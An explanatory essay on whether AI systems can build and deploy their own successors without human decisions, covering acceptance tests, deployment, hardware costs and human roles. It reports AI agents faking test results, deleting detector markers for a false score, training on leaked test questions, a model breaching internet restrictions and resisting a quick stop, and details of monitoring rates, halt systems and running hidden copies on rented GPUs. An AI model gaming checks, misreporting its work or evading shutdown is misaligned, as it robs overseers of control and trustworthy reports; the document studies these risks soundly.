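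A system can also estimate how much of a measured gain is due to luck. Suppose true gains from this kind of edit average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test has a standard error of 3 points. The best estimate of the true gain is then 1² / (1² + 3²), or a tenth, of the measured gain. If the system measures a gain of 6 points, it should expect a true gain of 0.6. To make this estimate, the system needs a reasonable idea of how large gains usually are, which it can get from its earlier retests.

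Even a perfect score describes only the candidate as it is now, whereas the Gödel machine's utility function also covers what comes later. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* says that the Huxley-Gödel Machine takes an agent's descendants into account to approximate this.

### Faked tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine

More test problems do not help if the system can change what the test measures. The clearest case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents edited themselves while running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log it reported that six tests of database software had all passed, with timings, although none had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such logs became part of the agent's context, so it continued as if its changes had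 passed.

Zhang and colleagues then had the system try to fix this fault. Their software added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran, so a marker in the model's own text meant that the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could score up to one point for avoiding imitated calls and, once it had none, up to one more for using tools every time. Each agent attempted three tasks, and the search ran for 150 rounds.

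One agent scored 1.67 by honest means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and tried several fixes, such as deleting invented results from the text. Another agent got the full 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It had removed the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The score was false whether or not the model was trying to cheat. In the code, the change looks like tidying up, with a comment about using a structured format in place of text markers.

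While the agents edited themselves, the researchers had already hidden the detector's code from them, because this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. The researchers discovered the false score because they could read the system's record of every change. Without human review, an automatic rule would have chosen this agent as the best of the run.

The detector was vulnerable because it relied on markers written by code that the agent could edit. The logging could have been part of the outer program, which the agent couldn't edit. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that evaluates the rest and can halt it. A system that relies on tests must not change them, unlike the Gödel machine, which may rewrite even its proof searcher because it needs a proof first.

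The test questions need protection as well as the code. *ImportAI 449* describes a training benchmark in which some agents downloaded the test questions and trained on them. The rule also has to use the original results instead of the system's own account of them, which Epoch AI found can leave out failed runs.

### Skills that the test leaves out

A successor can pass a fair test and still be worse at something the test does not cover. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are fairly reassuring on this point. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, and the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0%. But an agent that evolved only on Python tasks did worse in other languages than one that evolved on tasks in all of them, though still much better than the starting agent.

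Testing more skills can catch more losses, but every additional test can also raise a false alarm. If a system tests 50 skills separately and rejects any version that scores two standard errors below the old one on any of them, it will reject about two thirds of versions that have lost nothing. A stricter threshold for each skill avoids this but misses more real losses unless the tests are larger.

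Small losses can also build up, much as harmless copying errors were passed down through Hintze's lines of models. If each replacement lowers the score on some skill by half a point, a single comparison is unlikely to reveal the drop, but after 20 replacements the score is 10 points lower. Comparing each candidate with the original system as well as its immediate predecessor would reveal the decline.

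Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. If a new version makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 tests, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that answers a million requests a day would make about 1,000 serious mistakes a day.

### Whether the successor keeps the same aims

A successor might also use its abilities to pursue different aims. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks do not measure properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could widen the gap between a system's behaviour and its developers' intentions with each generation. Aims are harder to test than mathematical ability because a test can only sample behaviour, and a model with different aims may behave the same way in every situation tested.

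Arguably, a capable system would guard against this by itself. Suppose a system aims to cure diseases and could build a more capable successor that aims to make money. The successor would probably do less to cure diseases, so the system has a reason not to build it. A Gödel machine's acceptance rule includes this safeguard, because the machine compares the two futures by its current utility function. It would accept a successor with a different utility function only if it could prove that the switch served the current one.

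Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not modify that version given the chance. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means choosing the response they would have wanted to commit to before they knew their situation. If results depend only on an agent's outward behaviour, such an agent never has a reason to prefer modifying itself, because it could achieve the same results by behaving as the modified version would.

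Some agents have a reason to change how they make decisions even if their aims stay the same. Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent that threatens to retaliate, though retaliating would leave it worse off. An agent that follows either of the two most common decision theories would not retaliate when the time came, so its threat is not credible. It would therefore benefit from changing itself into an agent that would retaliate.

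The theorem's assumptions also exclude much of what matters for replacement. In its simplest version, the agent picks the best behaviour for all possible situations in one enormous calculation, which Demski and colleagues say is not feasible for a powerful agent. An agent that could do this would gain nothing from a successor that thinks better, although better thinking is the main reason for building one.

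A real system would also have to know its own aims and recognise them in its successor. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that cannot write out exactly what it wants will find it hard to guarantee that a successor will pursue it, especially in situations the agent does not understand. A language model's aims, so far as it has any, are somewhere in its weights, which it cannot normally inspect. The experiments on harnesses and weights did not test for aims. Their acceptance rules were based on scores, or only on whether the new version still worked. A system that follows such a rule may have a reason to reject a successor with different aims, but the rule would not make it do so.

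Protecting a system's aims in this way would help only if the aims were good to begin with. The same reasoning would lead the system to resist developers who wanted to correct its aims. Demski and colleagues therefore treat designing a system that willingly lets people change it as a separate problem.

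## Putting the successor into service

A successor that has passed its tests is still only a set of files or a test server, and people and other programs still send their requests to the old version. Software engineers have been automating the steps for moving work to a new version for decades, so this part of replacement needs no new research. But it can go wrong in some unusual ways when the old version carries out the steps itself.

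### The sequence

For a system with a new model, redeployment goes roughly like this:

1. Reserve machines with enough GPU memory for the successor.
2. Load the weights into that memory.
3. Start the serving software and the harness.
4. Send a few simple requests to check that the successor answers at all. This catches a missing file or a wrong setting.
5. Pass on the notes, the unfinished tasks and the access rights.
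6. Give the successor a small share of the new requests, then a larger one.
7. Watch for crashes, slow replies and complaints.
8. If there are too many, send the requests back to the old version.
9. If all goes well, stop the old version and free its machines, but keep its files.

A new harness around the same model skips the first two steps.

Step 5 is the least routine. While a model processes a text, the serving software stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. A successor with different weights would produce different results, so it can't use the stored ones and has to process the text again. This takes one accelerator about half a minute for a model with 27 billion weights and a conversation of 200,000 tokens. The old version therefore passes on text, such as its notes and a log of what it has done.

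The simplest way to deal with unfinished tasks is to let the old version complete them while new ones go to the successor. But a task that lasts for days may have to pass to the successor midway. Suppose the old version orders a part from a supplier and stops before recording the order. The successor finds no order in the notes and places a second one. Programmers avoid this by having the system record each action under a unique number before carrying it out, so that the supplier's computer can recognise a repeat.

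Access rights usually belong to the account that a program runs under, not to the weights. On a single rented machine, a successor started from the same account can read the same files and use the same passwords. This makes the handover easy, but for a while two versions can act on the same task and undo each other's work. A lock prevents this by allowing only the version that holds it to act. The lock expires after a set time, such as a minute, unless its holder renews it, so a crashed version can't block the other forever.

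### How ordinary software does it

Many Android phones store two copies of the operating system. The copy in use installs an update over the other one, and the phone then restarts with the updated copy. If that copy repeatedly fails to start, the phone goes back to the old one. The bootloader, a program that runs before either copy, makes this switch. Once the manufacturer has published the update, the process requires no human action.

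Companies that run large services add a gradual release. In outline, the release program looks like this:

```python
start(new)
for share in [0.01, 0.10, 0.50, 1.00]:
    send(new, share)          # the rest still goes to the old version
    wait(one_hour)
    if errors(new) > limit:
        send(old, 1.00)
        stop(new)
        exit()
stop(old)
```

A service with a million requests a day gets about 42,000 an hour, so the first stage gives the new version about 420 of them. If it fails on one request in 20, about 21 people will get a bad reply before the program switches back. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has a 34% chance of appearing in the first stage and a 98% chance in the second.

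Trying out a new version on a small share of live work works less well for a language model than for most software. A program can count crashes and timeouts, but a fluent wrong answer looks like any other reply. An agent on one machine may also have too little work to divide between versions. If it does 20 tasks a day, giving the new version 1% of them means one task every five days, so the agent has to rely on the tests it ran beforehand.

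The software that controls the servers can be faulty too. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), a bad change to such software in July 2025 disrupted one of its models for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search function for about 35. The software mainly managed low-priority work but also controlled some of the servers that customers used. OpenAI ended the disruption by restoring the previous code.

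### When the old version manages its own replacement

The bootloader and the release program are separate from the software they replace. An AI system that manages its own replacement without a separate program like these must shut itself down as the last step. If it shuts down too early, nothing is left to start the successor. This happened in one of the Fudan copying trials, when the system shut down the server running its own model.

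A faulty successor is especially serious because it also takes over the job of repairing faults. If it can no longer run commands, it can't restore the old version. If its judgement has deteriorated, it may not notice that anything needs repair, like GPT-5.6 Luna, which misread the effects of its own edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept working despite producing many broken versions because an outer program kept the earlier ones.

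Network engineers have a similar problem when they change a distant router's settings over a connection that the router itself provides. A mistake can cut them off from the device they need to correct. The router maker Juniper offers a command that applies new settings but restores the old ones after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms the change. An engineer who has been cut off can't confirm it, so the router recovers without help.

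An AI system could use the same method. A small outside program, the supervisor, would store the old version where neither version can alter it, start the successor, and restore the old version unless the successor passes a check by a deadline. The supervisor needs no intelligence and might be a few dozen lines long. It shouldn't rely only on the successor's own assessment, since a successor with poor judgement would report that all is well. It needs its own test questions and answers, and should keep using them for some time after the switch.

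Going back to the old version restores the program but does not recall messages, recover money or bring back deleted files. If the successor has rewritten the shared notes in a new format, the old version may be unable to read them, so the supervisor should save a copy of the notes before the switch. Some faults take weeks to appear. By then the old version's GPUs will be in use for other work, but its files take up only disk space, which is cheap enough to keep them for years.

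The system can't safely rewrite the supervisor, because a mistake there would leave the system with no way to recover. Keeping the supervisor fixed loses little, because it is a small program with little to improve.

### Two versions on one machine

Suppose that the system with Qwen3.5-27B on one rented H200 has a successor with the size and layout of Qwen3.6-27B, the next model in the series. vLLM's *Qwen3.6 27B* gives the command that starts the server and a short program that checks that the server answers by asking it for a haiku.

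The harder part is fitting both versions into 141 gigabytes of GPU memory. At 16 bits per weight, each takes up 54 gigabytes, and the stored results for the text come on top. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF* lists 64 layers, of which every fourth uses ordinary attention. Only these 16 layers store something for each token. Each stores two lists of numbers (keys and values) for each of 4 heads, with 256 numbers per list and 2 bytes per number:

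2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token

A conversation of the maximum length, 262,144 tokens, therefore needs about 17 gigabytes. The table shows the memory left on one H200. The last column is an upper limit because the serving software also needs working memory.

| Versions in GPU memory | Weights | Memory left | Room for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 16 bits | 54 GB | 87 GB | 1.3 million tokens |
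| Two at 16 bits | 108 GB | 33 GB | 500,000 tokens |
| One at 16 bits, one at 8 bits | 81 GB | 60 GB | 900,000 tokens |
| Two at 4 bits | 35 GB | 106 GB | 1.6 million tokens |

Both versions can fit in the GPU's memory, but only if the old one leaves room. By default, vLLM reserves about 90% of the memory when it starts, so that it can handle as much text as possible, and a second server would then fail to start. The old version therefore has to run with a smaller share from the beginning, or restart with one. If each server gets 48%, it has about 14 gigabytes left after loading the weights. That is enough for at most about 200,000 tokens, so neither version could handle a full-length conversation during the changeover.

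Running the successor at 8 bits would leave more memory free, but compression changes some answers, so the version on trial would differ slightly from the one that goes into service.

The alternative is to stop the old version first. Reading 54 gigabytes from a fast disk takes perhaps 20 seconds, and the serving software then needs a minute or more to get ready. No model is running during this gap, so the supervisor has to start the successor, test it and, if necessary, restart the old version. Stopping the old version first is the only option on a 24-gigabyte GPU, which has room for just one 4-bit version.

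The framework in Zhang and Li's weight-editing loop already carried out a simple version of this kind of replacement with a model of the same size. But the framework controlled the whole process, and the model had no users or unfinished tasks to hand over.

### Inside a developer

An AI company already has the release software, the GPUs and the files of its earlier models. A system there mainly lacks permission to use them to replace itself.

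An AI system may have more permission to put its successor into service than one would expect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) described the coding model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor the training run and find faults in it. Engineers used it to adapt the harness to the new model and trace errors users encountered. During the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex adjusted the number of GPUs as demand rose and fell, which is a step in redeployment.

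Early versions of the model helped OpenAI's staff train and launch later ones, so "itself" is a loose description. In the examples OpenAI gives, people chose the problems and used the results. OpenAI doesn't report how often staff had to correct the model, and it later estimated that its agents usually failed when they launched training runs or wrote serving code on their own. Agents may therefore lack the ability, as well as the permission, to put a successor into service, although running an existing release program is easier than writing a new one.

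In one example of the watching step, GPT-5.3-Codex in effect assessed its own trial period. A researcher wanted to know how much more the model got done per turn in early user tests. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifications, complaints and signs of progress, applied them to all the session logs and reported that users were happier than before. If it had failed to recognize some kinds of complaint, its rules would have missed them and its performance would have looked better.

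OpenAI already switches between model versions automatically for individual requests. When its software detects a raised risk of misuse for hacking, it may send the request to the older GPT-5.2. This is different from deciding that a new model should replace an old one altogether. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no publicly known system that designs its own successors. They also warn that research agents inside AI companies have insider access to code, data and models, so an attacker who took over such an agent could influence later models in ways that are hard to spot.

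OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains how a model gets permission at that company. It passes through three stages:

- In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in closed-off environments, and frontier training has no live internet access.
- In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work.
- In external deployment, customers use it.

A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a particular use is safe enough. The second stage matters most for self-replacement. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can at that stage give the model access to the company's code and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and on real-time monitoring.

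These reviews do stop finished models. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, so it might well have passed an acceptance rule that counted only completed tasks.

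Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that in July OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after it had, among other things, published test results it had been told to keep private. People decided on this rollback, and a count of crashes would not have revealed the fault that led to it.

In September, OpenAI had trouble quickly stopping a research model that had found a way past the internet restrictions of its training environment. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring software raised an alert and a person acknowledged it, but the expected automatic stop did not happen. Staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for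 11 days.

In November OpenAI announced a central halt system called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job gets a number, and that the serving software checks with Control Room whether the job may still use a model. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, the serving software refuses all requests. OpenAI put the check in the serving software because the code of individual jobs varies too much and changes too often to rely on for safety.

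Like the supervisor, Control Room is outside the systems it may have to stop. Jobs in which agents use a model also need a link to an approved safety case, so a successor that an agent started without that link should get no output from the model. Control Room only carries out decisions to stop. It does not prevent a model from attempting something harmful, and a person or a monitoring program still has to notice the attempt.

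### Outside a developer

Without a company's data centre, the system has to find machines, pay for them, keep them working and avoid being shut down by whoever notices it.

The hardware needed depends on the size of the model. Companies don't publish the sizes of closed frontier models, but the size of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is public. It has 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). The cloud company Hyperstack measured the model's files at 1,561 gigabytes and lists eight B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, as the minimum for running it. Two versions would not fit on those eight chips, so switching versions without interrupting service requires a second set.

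EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts late November 2026 rental prices at $2.95 an hour for an H100, $6.88 for an H200, $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. Spot capacity, which nobody has booked, can be much cheaper. *Nebius Aktie unter Druck* (2026) reports that customers of the cloud company Nebius paid an average of $1.56 for an H200 and $6.03 for a B300 over the 30 days to early December. The table shows what 30 days of continuous running would cost at these prices. It includes Kimi K2.6, a middle-sized model that has a trillion weights and needs eight H200s according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*.

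| Model | GPUs | At the EconoTimes price | At the Nebius spot price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 H200 | $5,000 | $1,100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8 H200s | $40,000 | $9,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 B300s | $62,000 | $35,000 |

Running both versions of Kimi K3 side by side for a day would add about $2,100 at the higher price. The changeover therefore costs little compared with the upkeep. The upkeep is tiny compared with the cost of developing such a model, but someone has to keep paying it every month.

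A single agent also gets poor value from these machines. On 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, Kimi K3 generates up to 370 tokens a second for one user, or about 32 million a day. If a GB300 rents for the same price as a B300, those tokens cost about $130 per million. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) puts the cost of running open models on rented GPUs at $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens when the GPUs are fully busy. The set-ups differ, but much of the gap comes from idle capacity, since the chips can serve many users at once. A system on its own would need work for many copies of itself, or paying customers, to get near the lower cost.

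Nebius can take back its low-priced spot machines at any time if a customer who pays more needs them, and the spot price can change every 15 minutes. On one evening in December, a B300 cost $1.00 an hour in Britain and $17.10 in another European region. A system that ran on spot capacity would have to move often, and sending Kimi K3's weights to a new location takes about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

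Sometimes no GPU servers are available to rent. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer who in September offered 100,000 yuan a month per server, well above the going rate, and could not find any for a three-month rental. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H200 rents had risen 160% since January. The market has loosened a little since then. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell by 10% in November, and that Elon Musk said small groups of GPUs were getting cheaper while large, well-connected ones were getting more expensive. A small group is enough to run one copy of a model, but not to train a new frontier model.

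Keeping a model running takes skill as well as money. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes an attempt to run the model on older chips than most instructions are written for. The serving program vLLM failed with a memory fault while loading the weights, but another, SGLang, worked. An unattended system would have to get past such problems itself, and the models that the UK AI Security Institute tested were relatively weak at this kind of work.

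Hintze expects that the secret spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because it needs so much computing power, though he adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this. His argument is strong for a model like Kimi K3, which needs a whole server of the most expensive chips and costs tens of thousands of dollars a month to run. It is weaker for a model with 27 billion weights, which can run on one rented H200, an ordinary order for a cloud company, or in compressed form on a graphics card that someone may have at home.

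## What "without human intervention" rules out

On the most useful reading of "without human intervention", nobody has to make a decision about the successor from the time the system starts work on a copy until the successor takes over. If the phrase excluded every human contribution, no AI system could replace itself. Even a system that might run for months without help on one rented H200 depends on the people who built the chip and whoever pays the rent.

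*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines autonomy similarly. In its autonomous form of recursive self-improvement, people give the system limited direction, but the system can still depend on them for machines and other resources. Anyone who claims autonomy in this sense has to specify how much people do and in which parts of the process.

### Seven roles

People can contribute in at least seven ways:

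- They build the loop, the outer program that runs the system, tests its changes and keeps or discards them. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has said "My job is to write loops", according to Buntz (2026).
- They start it. On one machine this takes a single command, but for an AI company it can be a momentous decision. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses it as a game in which another party faces the same choice.
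- They set the aim, such as a higher score on mathematics problems.
- They supply machines and money.
- They judge whether a changed version is better.
- They approve its release, which means letting it do real work.
- They maintain the hardware, for example by replacing failed chips and keeping the cooling running.

People can build and start the loop and pay for the machines before the round begins. "Without human intervention" mainly rules out people judging and approving the successor, because these are decisions about the successor and normally happen during the round. Maintenance also happens during the round, but a technician who replaces a power supply decides nothing about the successor.

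It is harder to say whether setting the aim counts as human intervention, because an aim can be one sentence or a list of problems that someone revises every week. An expert named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would divide the work into smaller tasks itself. With today's models, Yang said, people still decide which part of the code to improve. A system can meet the claim if a person gives it a single instruction at the start, but not if a researcher has to choose the next problem in the middle of the round.

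Better tests would not remove the need for that researcher. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* divides the choice of research direction into two problems, checking whether an idea worked and deciding which ideas are worth checking. Automatic scoring helps only with checking whether an idea worked.

### Who did what in the demonstrations

The table shows who filled each role in five demonstrations. Pan and colleagues ran the copying studies. The self-edited weights come from Zhang and Li's loop, which merged successful edits into the model.

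| Role | Copying studies | Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-edited weights | Autoresearch | Claude's work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the loop | people | people | people | people | people, with Claude writing much of the code |
| Starting it | people | people | people | people | people |
| Setting the aim | people | people | people | people | people |
| Machines and money | people | people | people | people | people |
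| Judging results | people, after the trial | automatic tests, though people found the faked ones | automatic test | automatic test | people, with help from Claude |
| Approving release | nobody, as the system started its own copy | outer program, for the archive only | outer program, within the experiment | no release | people |
| Maintaining hardware | people | people | people | people | people |

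In the first four columns, people were involved only before the loop started or after it finished. They could stay out of the loop partly because no successor was released to users, so a wrong decision by the outer program wasted only some computing time. Anthropic works on frontier models that millions of people use, and people still judge and approve that work along the way.

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers surveyed in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* have a human "on the loop", meaning that a program scores the changes but people audit the outcome and control deployment. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews each change. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its changes without human review. AI companies may be closer to a closed loop than the survey shows, since it covers only what they choose to publish.

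"People" in the last column can mean anything from writing every line to glancing at a summary. Anthropic measures how much people are involved with a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists over sixty tasks in AI research, including keeping large computer clusters running. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task, and a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, where AI "leads", a person still redirects it when needed and approves the output.

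Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude was at level 3 or above in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026. Neither this figure nor the 26% at level 4 shows how close Claude is to producing a successor alone, because a person is still needed if even one necessary task is at level 4.

The remaining human tasks also limit the pace. If they take 10% of the time, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

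### Acting alone and being impossible to stop

A thermostat turns the heating on without anyone's help, but anyone in the house can switch it off. Similarly, a self-replacing system could run without any person needing to act, even if people were still able to stop it when they objected.

Anthropic could halt its AI agents, but they hardly ever had to wait for a person to examine what they did. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring program checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second program checked the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagged share as one or two records in 1,000,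 so people saw roughly one record in every one to two million.

Whether people can stop a replacement also depends on how long the replacement takes. A training run that lasts weeks gives them plenty of time, but a new harness can start in seconds, faster than the 35 seconds that OpenAI's halt system allows. In September, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a research model. In that time, a system with access to its own trillion weights, stored at one byte each, could send the full set over a fast data-centre connection eleven times.

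A system can also be hard to stop and still depend on people. If copies of a model were running on thousands of machines rented under false names, people might not be able to find them all. But electricians, chip makers and cloud companies would still be keeping them running without knowing it.

### Being able and being allowed

A developer may require a person's approval because the system would fail without it, or only to keep control. The table doesn't show which reason applies. In the copying studies, researchers gave the models permission and access to find out what they could do. At a company, an agent may have the necessary skills but no permission to release a model. An agent may also have permission but lack the ability. For example, OpenAI estimates that its agents successfully launch a training run only about a third of the time.

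A developer could find out whether a process needs its human decisions by letting the system make them and comparing the results. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale. Mythos Preview's suggestions were better than the researcher's in 64% of the cases where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step had been good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

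If all research decisions were like one of these two groups, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two thirds of the decisions were wrong turns (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.50). That seems unlikely for skilled researchers. So Anthropic's researchers were contributing judgement as well as giving permission, at least when the company ran this test.

### Three hard cases

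Suppose an engineer set up a job that runs every night, and nobody has looked at it since. The job has an AI system write a new version of its own harness, tests that version, and installs it if it scores higher than the current one. This is replacement without human intervention, even though a person built and started the job and set its aim, because no person decides anything about the new version. If the job instead installed updates written by programmers, it would still run automatically, but the programmers would be making the improvements.

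The old job can't change the aim its engineer set, a weakness unrelated to autonomy. Anthropic notes that models' scores on SWE-bench rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. A job that used this benchmark to decide whether to accept a new version would now have trouble distinguishing a better version from an equally good one, and it has no way to determine that a harder test is needed.

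Suppose a reviewer has to approve every successor and always does. Read literally, "without human intervention" excludes this case, because the process stops when the reviewer is away. But the reviewer has so far added nothing to the system's ability to replace itself, since a program that always printed "approved" would have let through the same successors. The reviewer can still refuse a future one.

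This reviewer's records look the same as those of a careful reviewer who has seen only good versions. The company could tell the two apart by secretly including versions with known faults. If the reviewer approved 30 of these in a row, their chance of catching such a fault would almost certainly be below 10%.

Reviewers can become careless as the volume of code grows. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If review time had stayed the same, each line would get an eighth of the attention. Anthropic has added an automatic Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Automatic review helps with the volume, but it also shifts some of the judgment from people to the system.

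The last case is a system that hires people. It might pay a contractor to install a GPU, or someone to pass an identity check at a cloud company. These people act during the round, so a strict reading excludes the case. But they follow the system's directions and decide nothing about the successor, so the system is still replacing itself, much as a company that hires a plumber still runs itself. Hiring a machine-learning researcher to invent the new training method, or to judge whether the successor was better, would be different, because the researcher would be doing the part of the work that the system is claimed to do itself.

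Hiring people also restores some of the control that automation removes. A contractor may refuse the job, ask who the customer is or call the police, which a script can't do unless someone has programmed it to.

### What RAND found

In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues at RAND concluded that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This agrees with the table, where people set the aim in every column.

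The word "disclosed" matters because outsiders have little information. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much research the companies have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. The last would be the most useful for assessing the claim. Claude could write 80% of the code for a new model without contributing any of the ideas that improve it, and a few good ideas could matter more than all the code.

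### Five levels of autonomy

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, proposes five levels of self-improvement. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, the AI at the first level carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At the second, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after it goes into service. At the highest, it keeps refining its methods for improving AI.

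These levels describe who decides what to change, not who pays for the machines or repairs them, so a system could reach the top level and still depend on people for all its hardware. A high level also does not mean that the improvements are large or well established. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review that covers the proposal, treats autonomy and strength of evidence as separate things. Hyperagents, for example, rewrite their own method of improvement, as a top-level system would, but in the longest test the difference their head start made could have been due to chance.

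The scale does not include a timetable. CNA reports that the researchers see a fairly clear path in software engineering but greater obstacles in robotics and scientific discovery. They also want updates tested in verified environments before deployment. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, they accept that the process may need human supervision and enormous computing power, and that it is pointless if each successor costs more than it is worth. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

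Her point applies to a whole field, where people give up one role at a time and sometimes take one back. For a single replacement, the question has a clearer answer, because one can list the decisions people made during the round.

### Bentley, Thickstun and Aguirre

Experts who seem to disagree about self-improvement often define it differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that some leading companies count any AI contribution to improving models as self-improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process.

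John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, uses the broad meaning. He told the newspaper that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. *From AGI to ASI* agrees that weak loops of this kind, with people taking part, arguably already exist. This is true, but engineers have also used computers to design better computers for decades. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see the use of AI for AI research as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as more mundane. Both groups can accept the same facts, and a loop in which people make all the decisions is weak evidence that one could run without human decisions.

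Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned against the race to build more powerful AI. He means autonomous self-improvement when he calls the attempt probably the worst idea in the history of humanity. He says that Anthropic's figures show AI research "becoming closer and closer to fully autonomous". That trend is real, but the share of work that Claude leads could reach 100% with a person still supervising every task. In June, Anthropic thought the most likely future was that people would keep setting research directions and judging results while AI did most of the rest. But Elon Musk said in March that xAI might fully automate the improvement of its Grok models by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027.

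Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself is "nonsense". He thinks a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test the result exhaustively in the real world.

His point about training is the most serious, because no AI system in the experiments has done all the research that a better frontier model requires. But it is an objection only to many rounds of improvement. A system can improve itself once by replacing its harness with a better one, without changing its training.

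Hardware is less of an obstacle than he suggests. A better model can often run on the same chips as the old one. For example, Qwen3.6-27B can run on the H200 that ran Qwen3.5-27B. Over many rounds of replacement, old chips would hold the process back. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that physical work such as chip manufacture will slow self-improvement, since nobody can speed that work up at will. Self-improvement would still be possible.

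Exhaustive testing is too high a standard, because no company tests its models on every situation they might meet, and companies still produce better ones. Bentley has a good point about real-world tests, though, because a successor that does well on a benchmark may fail at work that has no answer key.

Another reply to Bentley is that no organism is self-sufficient. Animals can't make their own oxygen, and people can't make vitamin C, but we still say that they reproduce. Von Neumann likewise assumed that his self-reproducing machine would have a supply of parts. Maize is an even closer comparison. Its kernels stay on the cob, so it hardly spreads unless farmers plant it, but it still makes its own seeds.

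This reply works for machines, electricity and money. It doesn't work for the research, because relying on people to find the improvement is different from relying on them for power. It also doesn't work for judging which versions to keep. Over thousands of years, farmers chose which maize plants to grow again, and much of the crop's improvement came from those choices. Similarly, if people select an AI system's successors, its improvement depends on their choices, even if the system writes every line of the new version.

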